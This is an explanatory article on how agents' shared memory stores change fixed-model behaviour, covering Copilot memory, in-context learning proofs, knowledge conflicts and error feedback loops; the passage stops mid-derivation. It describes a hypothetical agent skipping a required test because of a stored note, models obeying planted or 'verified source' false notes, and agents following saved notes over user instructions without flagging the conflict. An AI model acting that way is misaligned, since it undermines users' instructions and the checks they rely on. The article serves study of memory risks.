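# Memory and retrieval as an informal learning channel in multi-agent LLM systems

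## How agents store and reuse text

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the numerical values set by training. Developers normally finish training before release, and a model whose weights then stay unchanged during use is a *fixed model*. A model's *context* is all the text it receives for one step: the instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier steps, and anything a program has fetched from elsewhere. Language models are stateless, as *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) notes, so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a program puts it back into the context.

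An *agent* is a language model inside a program that carries out the model's outputs as actions, such as editing a file or querying a database, and feeds the results back as new context. Many agents keep nothing from one task to the next. Others have a *memory store*, which is text kept outside the model that stays available in later sessions. A *write* adds, changes or deletes text in the store. *Retrieval* selects stored text and places it in the context for the current task. An agent with a memory store can therefore behave differently over time even if the model stays the same.

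Retrieval-augmented generation, an older technique than agent memory, looks up passages in a document collection and shows them to the model before it answers. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent state, distinguishes the two by who fills the collection. A retrieval system usually reads documents that people have curated, while an agent with memory fills its store from its own observations and actions and so can later read its own mistakes.

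Agents in a multi-agent system can each have a separate store, or they can read and write a *shared store*. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has both arrangements. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes one store of facts per code repository, which three agents share: one reviews proposed changes, one writes code, and one works in the command line. By March the feature was on by default for individual subscribers to two paid plans, according to *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (GitHub, 2026). Copilot stores each user's personal preferences separately. According to the documentation for VS Code, a code editor that includes Copilot, these preferences apply only in that user's own sessions, while repository facts are available to everyone who has access to the repository and to the memory feature.

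### Episodes, facts and skills

Researchers usually classify the contents of a memory store as episodic, semantic or procedural, which are terms from cognitive science. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* applied these terms to language agents in 2023, and *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) still organises the field this way.

An *episode* is the raw record of one task or event, including its actions, observations and outcome. Generative Agents, a social simulation from 2023, kept a log of what each simulated character observed. It retrieved events from the log using a score that combined recency, importance and relevance to the current situation.

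Facts are statements that no longer depend on the occasion that produced them. In GitHub's example, Copilot finds while reviewing a change that the same version number appears in three files, and it stores the fact that the number must match in all three. The entry also includes the file and line of each occurrence and a sentence on why the match matters.

A procedure, or skill, tells the agent how to do something. In *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a skill is a folder with a written specification, prompts and helper scripts. After a failed task, a language model reads the full trace, picks the skill most responsible for the failure and rewrites its files. The library grew from five skills to 41 on one benchmark and 235 on another.

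These kinds of memory are only loosely separated, and *consolidation*, the rewriting of episodes or older entries into summaries, rules or skills, moves content between them. Reflexion, another early agent, reflected on its failed attempts and stored conclusions, for example that a kitchen had no dishwasher. Ding and colleagues add that older cognitive architectures separated the kinds by design, whereas in most language agents a skill, a fact and an episode are all text entries that differ only by a tag. The difference still affects risk, because a wrong fact is only one piece of evidence in the model's decision, while a wrong skill is something the agent executes.

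### The read and write cycle

Let $x_t$ be the text of task number $t$, and let $M_{t-1}$ be the contents of the store just before that task begins. The agent first retrieves

$$c_t = R(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $R$ is whatever rule selects the stored text. The model then produces its actions $y_t$ from the task and the retrieved text together:

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_t, c_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. It has no subscript $t$, because the weights are the same for every task. The tilde means that the model draws its output from a probability distribution, so identical inputs can still give somewhat different outputs. When the task is over, the store becomes

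$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the episode and $U$ is the rule for writing. $U$ may append the whole record, extract one sentence from it, rewrite older entries, or leave the store alone. The new store $M_t$ is what the agent searches on task $t+1$.

Suppose the same request arrives as task 5 and again as task 50. The task text and the weights are identical both times, so the distribution of outputs can change only through $c$. For that to happen, a write between the two tasks must change what $R$ returns for this request, and the model must respond to the difference (the next section discusses why it does). A store can therefore grow for months without affecting a given task if none of the new entries are retrieved for it. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula and makes the same point, that memory affects behaviour through the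 retrieval term and leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

Designs differ mainly in how text is retrieved ($R$) and how it is written ($U$). When a Copilot session starts, the program fetches the most recent memories for the repository and puts them in the prompt. Agents write by calling a storage tool whenever they find something likely to matter later. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tests Spark, a commercial shared memory service. In its experiments, the agent sees stored text only if it chooses to search, and the program commits writes only after the task has ended and the agent has reflected on the result.

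In their experiment, the cycle changed agents' behaviour without changing the models' weights. Agents handled 97 simulated bank-customer requests, four times each, and succeeded when the bank's database ended in the correct state. The control agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. Agents with a store matched the control on the first attempt and did better on later ones. Mistral Large reached 1.6 times the control's success rate when told only whether it had completed each task correctly, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct actions after each failure. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 0.248 to 0.397. Each model also did better than its own control when it read a store built by the other. All three researchers work for the company that makes Spark. Because the agents repeated the same 97 tasks, the results are better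 evidence that agents reuse stored answers than that they cope with new problems.

### A note about a slow test

A hypothetical case shows the same cycle with two agents. Coding agent A is correcting documentation in a software project. One of the project's automated tests takes twenty minutes, and A reasonably decides that a change to documentation does not need it. A adds a line to the team's shared notes file saying that the test is slow and may be skipped. A week later, agent B gets the job of changing the code that the test covers. The program retrieves notes about the project's tests, including A's line, into B's context, and B skips the test.

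In the notation above, A works on task $s$ and B on a later task $t$. A wrote the note into $M_s$, no write between the two tasks removed it, so it was still in $M_{t-1}$, and $R(M_{t-1}, x_t)$ returned it. If the two agents had kept separate stores, B could not have retrieved the note, though A could still have told B directly. No one retrained B or gave it a new instruction. A had skipped the test because the change touched only documentation, but the note did not include that reason.

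Copilot's shared store is similar enough to this case to show what would happen to such a note in a real product. According to the VS Code documentation, Copilot deletes facts that go unused for 28 days, so a week-old note would still be there, and successful validation and use can reset the timer. GitHub also prompts its agents to check the lines of code an entry cites before relying on it, and to store useful entries again to refresh their dates. GitHub tested this check by planting false entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or missing lines. It reports that agents caught the contradictions and corrected the entries in all its test cases. A's note would be harder to catch because the test it cites exists and is slow, and no line of code contradicts the claim that one may skip it.

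### Why the channel is informal

The standard way to change a released model is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. *Memento* (2025) divides continual learning for agents into methods that update the model's weights and methods that freeze the model and attach an external memory. A team that fine-tunes a model usually chooses a dataset, trains the model on it, evaluates the result and releases it under a new version number. Tablan and colleagues write that every weight update requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and can make the model lose earlier abilities.

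Text written to a memory store usually doesn't go through these steps. The equivalent of a dataset is whatever happened during the task. The model's name and version stay the same, but a single entry, which in the example was just one line in a file, can take effect in the next session that retrieves it.

Some systems check the text that agents store. Spark runs incoming entries through a safety filter, a quality filter and a search for duplicates, though no person reviewed them in the banking experiment. Memento-Skills can run a generated test on a rewritten skill and restore the old version if the test fails. Before the wider rollout of Copilot's memory, GitHub compared the product with and without it on real users. Developers merged 90 per cent of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83 per cent without. The comparison evaluated the memory system as a whole and could not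 cover entries that agents had yet to write. Researchers study such checks less often than they study retrieval and writing. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined, 269 dealt with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 87 dealt with validating what an agent writes and 27 with rollback, which means undoing a bad entry's consequences. Products may do better or worse than the research. The VS Code documentation advises teams to keep reviewed requirements in project files under version control, where changes go through the team's normal review.

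People can read and remove stored text, which is a large advantage over weights. The owner of a repository can open a settings page, find A's note among the Copilot memories and delete it for everyone. Nobody can find the sentence that taught a fine-tuned model to skip a test by inspecting its weights. But deletion can be incomplete. Asking Copilot in conversation to forget an entry only lowers the entry's standing, and permanent removal requires the settings page. More generally, Ding and colleagues warn that deleting an entry from the main store can leave its content in summaries and other copies derived from it.

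### Whether this is learning

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that improves in this way has learned anything. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* settles the matter by definition, since it counts any write to long-term memory as learning. Zhou and colleagues give a fuller version. They take the thing that learns to be the agent's policy, meaning the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and they write it so that the store appears in it:

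$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

The term $\mu$ is the probability that the system retrieves entry $c$, and $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is the probability that the fixed model takes a given action once it has that entry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agent B retrieves A's note 60 per cent of the time and something irrelevant otherwise, and that B skips the test with probability 0.9 when it sees the note and 0.05 when it does not. B then skips the test with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56, up from 0.05 before A wrote the note. The change in $M$ has changed the policy, so by this definition the system has learned, although the behaviour it learned is bad.

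Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, accept that the whole system can improve but deny that the model has learned. They reserve "internalized memory" for a durable change in the weights or another trained component, and call everything in an external store a memo. They compare a memo to a diary entry, which helps a person only when they consult it, unlike a lesson they have absorbed and can use anywhere. The definition can be tested by withholding the stored entry and seeing whether the ability remains. Without A's note, B runs the slow test like any other. The model's own competence is the same in every session, which they write as $\theta_t = \theta_0$.

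Xu and colleagues also argue that this difference puts the fixed model at a practical disadvantage when tasks combine known elements in new ways. Suppose a field has $k$ concepts, and each of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs has its own correct answer. If the store holds a worked example for a pair, it can supply the answer. For every other pair, the fixed model has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves, and they assume its accuracy on these pairs is at most $\bar{\alpha}$. With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs. If $\bar{\alpha}$ is 50 per cent and the target is 90 per cent overall, the store needs at least 152 worked pairs, and this number grows roughly with the square of $k$. A model that trains on the examples can need far fewer if the rule for combining concepts is simple enough to learn.

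The result depends on $\bar{\alpha}$. If the model can infer the rule from a few retrieved examples and reaches 90 per cent on new pairs, the required number falls to zero and the theorem becomes uninformative. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also concede that large models often infer such rules, and that none of their experiments compares the two methods on a leading model with equal computing power.

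In *Memento-Skills*, stored skills helped on new problems where retrieval could find a near match. On test questions it had not seen, the system scored 66.0 per cent on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, and 38.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions. A version that could retrieve skills but not improve them scored 52.3 and 17.9 per cent. The benefit therefore extended beyond the questions used for practice, which would not happen with a plain lookup table. But the GAIA test had only 65 questions, so the gain there was about nine answers, and most of the skills from GAIA practice were never used in the test because no test question was similar enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, where questions are grouped by subject, a skill learned from one biology question was often useful for another.

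Both sides agree on the mechanics and would predict the same behaviour from agent B. The choice of definition matters more for what people test and build. Someone who regards the model alone as the learner may evaluate it once, with an empty store, and would see B run the slow test. Someone who regards the model and its store as one learner has to test them together, and test again as the store changes. On design, Zhou and colleagues hold that continual learning need not take place in the weights at all. Xu and colleagues would keep retrieval for recent, local or fast-changing information and add a slower path that trains selected experience into the model, with records of where each item came from and saved versions to return to. They acknowledge that a bad entry could also be trained into the model, where it would be harder to find and remove than a line in a notes file.

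## How retrieved text changes the behaviour of a fixed model

The read and write cycle has an effect only if the model responds to the retrieved text. Researchers call this ability in-context learning and have partly explained it mathematically. They are also increasingly measuring how much it helps agents, and have studied why some entries change behaviour far more than others.

### In-context learning

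*In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a task, format or preference from text in its input, with no change to its weights. Researchers first noted it in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. If the input contains three product reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth with no label, the model will usually label the fourth in the same one-word form. Agents also do this with less neatly structured text. A coding agent that has just read several descriptions of past changes, each starting with a ticket number, will probably start its own with one.

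How well this works depends on how many rules could explain the examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes a test with two pools of ten worked examples. Several rules could explain the examples in one pool, while those in the other pointed to a single rule. The experimenters put two, four or eight examples from one pool in the prompt and asked the model about a case the prompt did not contain. Accuracy was higher with the single-rule pool, and the gap generally grew with more examples.

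A's note about the slow test is like an example from the ambiguous pool, since it fits a rule for documentation changes and a rule for all changes equally well.

### Context as a temporary weight change

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding text to the context has the same effect on part of a model as a specific change to its weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector (a list of numbers). A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information from other tokens into the current one, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. In the simplest version of a block, context can reach the feed-forward network only through the attention layer's output.

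Let $x$ be the current token and $C$ the context. The attention layer's output is $A(x)$ without the context and $A(C,x)$ with it. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. With the context present, the network computes $W A(C,x)$. The question is whether some change $\Delta W$ would give the same result with the context absent:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C,x)$$

Subtracting $W A(x)$ from both sides gives

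$$\Delta W\, A(x) = W\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is a known vector, so what remains is to find a matrix that turns $A(x)$ into it. One such matrix is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

When this matrix multiplies $A(x)$, the numerator contains $A(x)^{\top}A(x)$, which equals $\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$ and cancels the denominator, leaving the required vector. The rest of the block then receives the same numbers as before and produces the same output. The formula works only if $A(x)$ is non-zero. Other matrices would also work, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

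A small case makes this concrete. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A(C,x) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without the context, the network computes $W A(x) = (2,0)$. With it, the result is $W A(C,x) = (2,3)$. The context has changed the attention output by $(0,1)$, which $W$ turns into $(0,3)$. Since $A(x)$ has length 1,

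$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the two sides agree.

### Limits of the result

The change $\Delta W$ is one column times one row, so it has rank one. It affects only the part of an input that lies along $A(x)$. In the example, both $W$ and $W + \Delta W$ turn $(0,1)$ into $(0,3)$.

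The change also depends on the query. If another token's attention output is $(1,1)$ with or without the context, the correct update for it is zero. Reusing the old $\Delta W$ would give $(2,6)$ instead of the model's actual output, $(2,3)$. A single saved change therefore cannot exactly replace a given note for every query. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single approximate update to up to 100 queries at a time, and its error on new queries shrank as they used more. They tried this only on a one-block model that predicts numbers.

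Without context, $A(C,x)$ equals $A(x)$ and $\Delta W$ is zero. The computer never changes $W$. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because it belongs to a different calculation that would have given the same output, so the theorem doesn't settle the dispute over whether the model has learned.

The theorem also doesn't show that the model picks up anything correct. It applies equally to false and true notes, and even to an untrained network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the token-by-token updates as gradient descent, the usual method of training, but they point out that any sequence of changes can take that form if one chooses the error measure to suit. They found a closer match to real training in a special case, a simplified attention layer with hand-picked weights, where example pairs in the context had the same effect as one training step that reduces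 squared error. In small transformers, the implicit updates and actual fine-tuning reduced the error in similar ways, but these models were trained on linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line relation to numbers, and such data is very different from agents' notes.

In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (December 2025), Innocenti and Achour extended a result that they describe as limited to the last token and the first block. Their version holds for any token position and any block. It also includes two standard parts of real transformers, skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the vectors). Here the context corresponds to a rank-one change in the weights plus a change in the biases, which are constants the network adds. They confirmed the formula on a five-block transformer, again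 with linear regression. The formula covers one step of text generation, not an agent's whole answer, and they leave tests on models trained on language to later work. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) gives a similar proof for blocks like those in Gemma, Google's family of open models, and extends it to a whole network.

### What agents gain from retrieved experience

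The theory leaves open whether the text in a memory store makes agents better at their work. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues tested this in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), using Ministral 3-8B, a small open model, in two text-based simulations. ALFWorld has household tasks such as cleaning or heating an object, and ScienceWorld has school-level science tasks. The store held complete records of attempts by a scripted expert, including some failures, and stayed the same throughout. The program retrieved up to four records that resembled the current task and placed them in the system prompt, the block of instructions at the start of the input. The model received no feedback to learn from.

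With the weights fixed, success rose from 4.5 to 64.2 per cent on ALFWorld and from 10.4 to 35.2 per cent on ScienceWorld, averaged over three runs. Ferraz and colleagues also report higher scores for models they fine-tuned to make better use of retrieved records, but those results combine retrieval with a change in the weights.

In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, by contrast, the agents wrote the store themselves. After each request, the agent wrote at most one rule, stating what to do in what situation. An agent that knew only that it had failed could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. When it was told only whether it had succeeded, it went from 5 to 14. Of the 84 tasks that the control never solved, the model solved 22 with corrections and five without them.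 But without corrections, it was more likely to solve a task again on the next attempt after solving it once, doing so 88 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent with corrections. Each condition ran only once.

Stronger models can also benefit. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), each model drew guidelines from its own earlier runs, then applied them to the same tasks as the other models. The table shows the three sets of results together.

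| Source | Model | Content of the store | Success without store (%) | Success with store (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferraz and colleagues, ALFWorld | Ministral 3-8B | Expert records | 4.5 | 64.2 |
| Ferraz and colleagues, ScienceWorld | Ministral 3-8B | Expert records | 10.4 | 35.2 |
| Tablan and colleagues | Mistral Large | Rules from success or failure alone | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| Tablan and colleagues | Mistral Large | Rules from corrections | 6.4 | 17.0 |
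| Tablan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Rules from corrections | 24.8 | 39.7 |
| *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* | gpt-oss-120b | All its own guidelines | 39.9 | 51.2 |
| *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* | Gemma-4-31B | All its own guidelines | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* | DeepSeek-V3.2 | All its own guidelines | 79.8 | 89.3 |
| *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* | GLM-5 | All its own guidelines | 87.5 | 87.5 |
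| *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* | GPT-5.5 | All its own guidelines | 92.3 | 95.2 |

The sizes of the gains can't be compared across sources because the tasks and stores differ. Within the last five rows, models with more room to improve did not always gain more. Gemma failed more than a third of the tasks without its guidelines and gained about one point from them, while DeepSeek started much higher and gained almost ten.

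Performance also depends on which model built the store. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9 per cent of the time with the store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, compared with 17.0 per cent while building its own. Tablan and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger model having solved more tasks. Timing may also have contributed, since the borrowed store was complete from the first attempt, while Mistral's own store began empty.

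### How well an entry fits the task

Ferraz and colleagues divided their tasks into easy and hard types, which let them measure the effect of similarity. With no records, Ministral succeeded on 0 per cent of hard ALFWorld tasks. Four records from easy tasks raised this to 7.1 per cent, and four from hard tasks raised it to 62.8 per cent. They suggest that the records from easy tasks still helped by showing how to phrase actions and how to divide a task into steps.

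More records did not always help. On hard ScienceWorld tasks, success fell from 18.0 per cent with one hard-task record to 13.0 per cent with four. With gpt-oss-120b, *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* reports 55.4 per cent when the program retrieved about 29 guidelines per task and 51.2 per cent when it supplied all of them.

An entry can also do harm even when it concerns the right task. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents full records of successful ALFWorld attempts, but the records used an older syntax for some actions. Compared with having no records, success fell from 72.4 to 20.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model, from 87.3 to 69.4 per cent for the 72B version, and from 78.4 to 59.7 per cent for the newer gpt-5.4-mini. Rewriting the outdated actions in 19 of 877 lines raised the 14B model's success to 82.1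 per cent, higher than with no records. Cutting the records to about an eighth of their length raised it only to 23.1 per cent, so long inputs were not the main cause of its decline. The agents had evidently copied the form of the old actions along with the plan (the next section covers the general tendency to copy similar past records).

Both teams retrieved full records for ALFWorld tasks but got opposite results. The outdated syntax in Li and colleagues' original records explains much of the difference. When they switched to fresh records in the current syntax, full records raised the smaller Qwen model's success to 79.9 per cent. The prompts also differed, because Li and colleagues kept one human-written example in every condition, while Ministral had a list of action templates and no example. A model that hasn't seen a worked example has more to gain from its first few records.

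### Conflict with what the model already knows

Retrieved text sometimes contradicts what a model learned in training, which researchers call a *knowledge conflict*. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a question about France that follows the statement "The capital of France is London." In early experiments, models often gave the answer from training despite such statements.

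Newer results suggest the opposite. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), five models read a single source, with nothing in the prompt to bring up their own knowledge of the subject. Four of the five followed the source in 94 to 100 per cent of cases, and the certainty of their trained knowledge made little difference. Part of the disagreement with earlier work may come from how experimenters write the false text. Replacing one name with another can leave an incoherent passage, which the model is less likely to follow. In a 2024 experiment with fluent false passages, models followed the text 96 per cent of the time. A well-written false entry in a memory store is therefore likely to have more influence than a garbled one.

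*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context influenced models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable predicted this resistance better than how well known it was. This is awkward for agent memory, because fast-changing information is one of the main things Xu and colleagues would keep in a store.

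Even irrelevant text can change a model's answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2024 study of six models in which, in more than 60 per cent of cases, an unrelated passage before a question led them to drop an answer they otherwise gave correctly. A retrieval system that always returns something may therefore do worse on some questions than one that can return nothing.

Earlier research identified attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, that seemed to favour either context or trained knowledge. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work found that these heads can swap roles after a small change in the conflict between the two, so adjusting one head is not a reliable way to control which one the model uses.

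A's note concerns the tests of a single project, which the model's training is unlikely to have covered, so it creates no conflict over facts. At most, it goes against a general habit of running tests before changing code.

### Examples, facts and instructions

An agent can store the same experience in several forms. A could have written "this test takes twenty minutes", which is a fact, or "skipped this test while editing the documentation", which is an example. The line A did write gives permission, so it works much like an instruction.

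The text around an instruction can change how a model follows it. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes prompts that tell Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct how to interpret a word and then use the word in a sentence. Across 870 word pairs, the effect of the instruction depended on how the later sentence used the word, and one sentence of contrary usage could reverse it. The experiment covered only one older model and a narrow task, but if the finding carries over to agents, a stored example could weaken a written rule without mentioning it.

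Labels also affect how models answer. In a 2026 experiment by Kumar and Chopra, models were shown trivia questions with notes that supported the wrong answer and were marked as coming from a "verified source". Seven of the eight models changed between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers they had previously got right. Assertive wording may matter less in ordinary documents than in controlled tests. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites work in which it increased models' use of a passage in controlled tests, but had almost no relation to use in real documents.

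### Position in the input

The program that runs an agent decides where retrieved text goes, and this can determine which of two conflicting instructions the model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open models with up to 122 billion parameters, most of them both with and without a reasoning step before the answer. In one experiment, a user's instruction conflicted with a note that the agent had supposedly saved in an earlier session. Among replies that followed either one, the model followed whichever came first in 72 to 95 per cent when both were in the same message, but in only 23 to 63 per cent when they were in separate messages.

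Models are supposed to prioritize the system message, where the company running the agent puts its policies. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with a later line from the user, a tool or a saved note, the Qwen models in this study usually followed the later line. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system and developer messages above the user's, mostly followed the policy when they acted at all. The study did not include the leading closed models, so it doesn't show how they would handle the same conflicts.

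Suppose B's user writes "run every test before you finish", and the program inserts A's note above that line in the same message. These results suggest that most of the open models would probably follow the note. The user might not learn this from B's reply, because Laddha and colleagues, using a keyword search, found a warning or hedge about the conflict in at most 2.9 per cent of replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions.

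## Errors that return when agents store their own work

Suppose a hospital's agent answers questions by writing code that searches patient records. Someone asks how many patients received a certain drug, and the agent counts prescriptions instead of patients, so its answer is too high. It stores the question and the code. A month later, someone asks a similar question about another drug. The retrieval system gives the agent the old code as an example, and the agent counts prescriptions again. It stores this code too, and with two records of the same mistake, the next similar question is more likely to retrieve one of them. This is a *feedback loop*: stored text shapes an agent's output, and the agent then stores that output. It can happen with only one agent and without anyone intending harm.

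### Four rules for adding records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this loop in three agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicts a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identifies network attacks from traffic data. The medical agent ran 2,392 tasks, the driving agent 2,000 and the network agent 1,200, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The driving agent's memory started with 180 records and the other two with 100 each. For every task, the program retrieved the most similar past tasks and their outputs: four for the medical agent, three for the network agent and one for the driving agent.

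Each agent ran separately under four rules for storing its work. With a fixed store, it added nothing. Under the add-all rule, it stored every task with its output. The other two rules used *selective addition*, which keeps only the work that passes a filter. In one, a language model judged the output. The other filter compared the output with the correct answer or, for driving, with the recorded path, as a substitute for a careful human reviewer.

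| Rule | Medical: accuracy (%) | Medical: final records | Driving: success (%) | Driving: final records | Network: accuracy (%) | Network: final records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.89 | 100 | 40.53 | 180 | 60.25 | 100 |
| Add all | 13.04 | 2,411 | 32.48 | 2,125 | 60.00 | 1,300 |
| Model as filter | 31.35 | 1,881 | 37.03 | 1,161 | 60.67 | 1,083 |
| Ground truth as filter | 38.86 | 1,012 | 50.94 | 1,178 | 63.33 | 860 |

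Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that added nothing on the medical and driving tasks, and almost the same on the network tasks. Which records were kept mattered more than how many. In driving, the two filters kept nearly the same number of records, but their success rates differed by about 14 percentage points.

More surprisingly, the model filter more than doubled accuracy on the medical tasks compared with the add-all rule, even though more than half of the records it let in must have been wrong. The filter was just the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. It let in almost 1,800 records, but at 31.35 per cent accuracy, only about 750 tasks ended correctly. The filter may have helped because the runs without a finish signal contained broken or incomplete code, which makes an especially bad example.

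The experiment doesn't show that storing everything is worse than having no memory, because no agent ran with an empty store. Even the fixed stores held examples prepared in advance from training data.

### Experience following

Xiong and colleagues explain these results by what they call *experience following*: when the current task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. They scored both similarities for every task, for example by running a plagiarism detector on the medical agent's code. As the stores grew, the program found closer matches, and the outputs became more like the retrieved ones.

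This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. The researchers also plotted running averages, which can rise together over a long run for other reasons. A second experiment on the driving agent tests the effect of stored errors more directly. For each rule, the researchers ran a comparison that retrieved the same past tasks but replaced the agent's stored output with the recorded path. Any difference between the two runs came from the content of the records, not from which tasks were retrieved.

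From the start, the agent did worse with its own outputs than with the recorded paths. Under the add-all rule and the model filter, the gap widened during the run, as one would expect if new errors were entering the store and causing more. The paper calls this *error propagation*. With the ground-truth filter, the gap closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own filtered outputs. A separate test added random noise to the initial driving records and kept the store fixed. Performance dropped within 500 tasks, so bad examples can do harm even before any feedback occurs.

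### Deleting records by past usefulness

Deleting records can also improve a store. Xiong and colleagues tested two deletion rules. The first removes records that the program has rarely retrieved lately, which for the medical agent meant not once in 200 tasks. The second applies once the program has retrieved a record about five times, and deletes the record if the average score of the tasks that used it is too low. The same evaluator scored outputs for both addition and deletion.

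| Evaluator | Deletion rule | Medical (%) | Driving (%) | Network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | None | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Model | Rarely used | 30.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| Model | Low past usefulness | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Model | Both | 29.5 | 35.6 | 53.8 |
| Ground truth | None | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Ground truth | Rarely used | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Ground truth | Low past usefulness | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
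| Ground truth | Both | 42.9 | 49.8 | 63.5 |

Deleting rarely used records saved a lot of space with little loss in performance. With both rules and the ground-truth evaluator, the medical agent scored 42.9 per cent with 248 records, compared with 38.9 per cent with 1,012.

Deleting records by usefulness improved all three agents when the usefulness scores came from ground truth. Part of the benefit came from removing records that looked relevant but did not help. Xiong and colleagues use the term *misaligned experience replay* for cases where the stored task resembles the new one but the agent's output is quite different from the stored output. Such a record can be entirely correct and still take the place of a more useful example.

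When the model was the evaluator, the same rule lowered the network agent's accuracy by more than seven points. The evaluator had limited knowledge of the task, so it sometimes gave low scores to good outputs, and the rule then deleted the records used to produce them. A wrong record can also survive if the errors it causes look convincing. The network agent's store ended up slightly larger with deletion than without it, at 1,115 records against 1,083, so the evaluator must have approved more new records while accuracy was falling.

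### A worked model of a self-filled store

An illustrative model with invented numbers shows how much depends on the filter. Suppose an agent gets 20 per cent of its tasks wrong without memory. With memory, it retrieves one record per task. It errs 80 per cent of the time if that record is wrong and 10 per cent of the time if it is right. Let $q$ be the share of wrong records in the store. The agent's error rate is then

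$$E(q) = 0.8q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.7q$$

If the agent stores every output, a share $E(q)$ of the new records is wrong. The store settles when new records contain the same share of errors as old ones:

$$q = 0.1 + 0.7q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The agent now fails a third of its tasks, compared with a fifth without memory.

Now add a filter that stores every right output but only a quarter of the wrong ones. The store settles where

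$$q = \frac{0.25\,E(q)}{0.25\,E(q) + 1 - E(q)}$$

which gives $q \approx 3.4$ per cent and an error rate of about 12.4 per cent, so memory helps. The break-even point is $q = 1/7$, where the error rate is 20 per cent again. A filter that keeps all the right outputs stays below this point as long as it stores fewer than two thirds of the wrong ones.

Without a filter, the decline can take a long time to show. Suppose the agent starts with 100 right records, stores everything and is equally likely to retrieve any record. On average, once the store holds $N$ records,

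$$q = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 - (100/N)^{0.3}\right)$$

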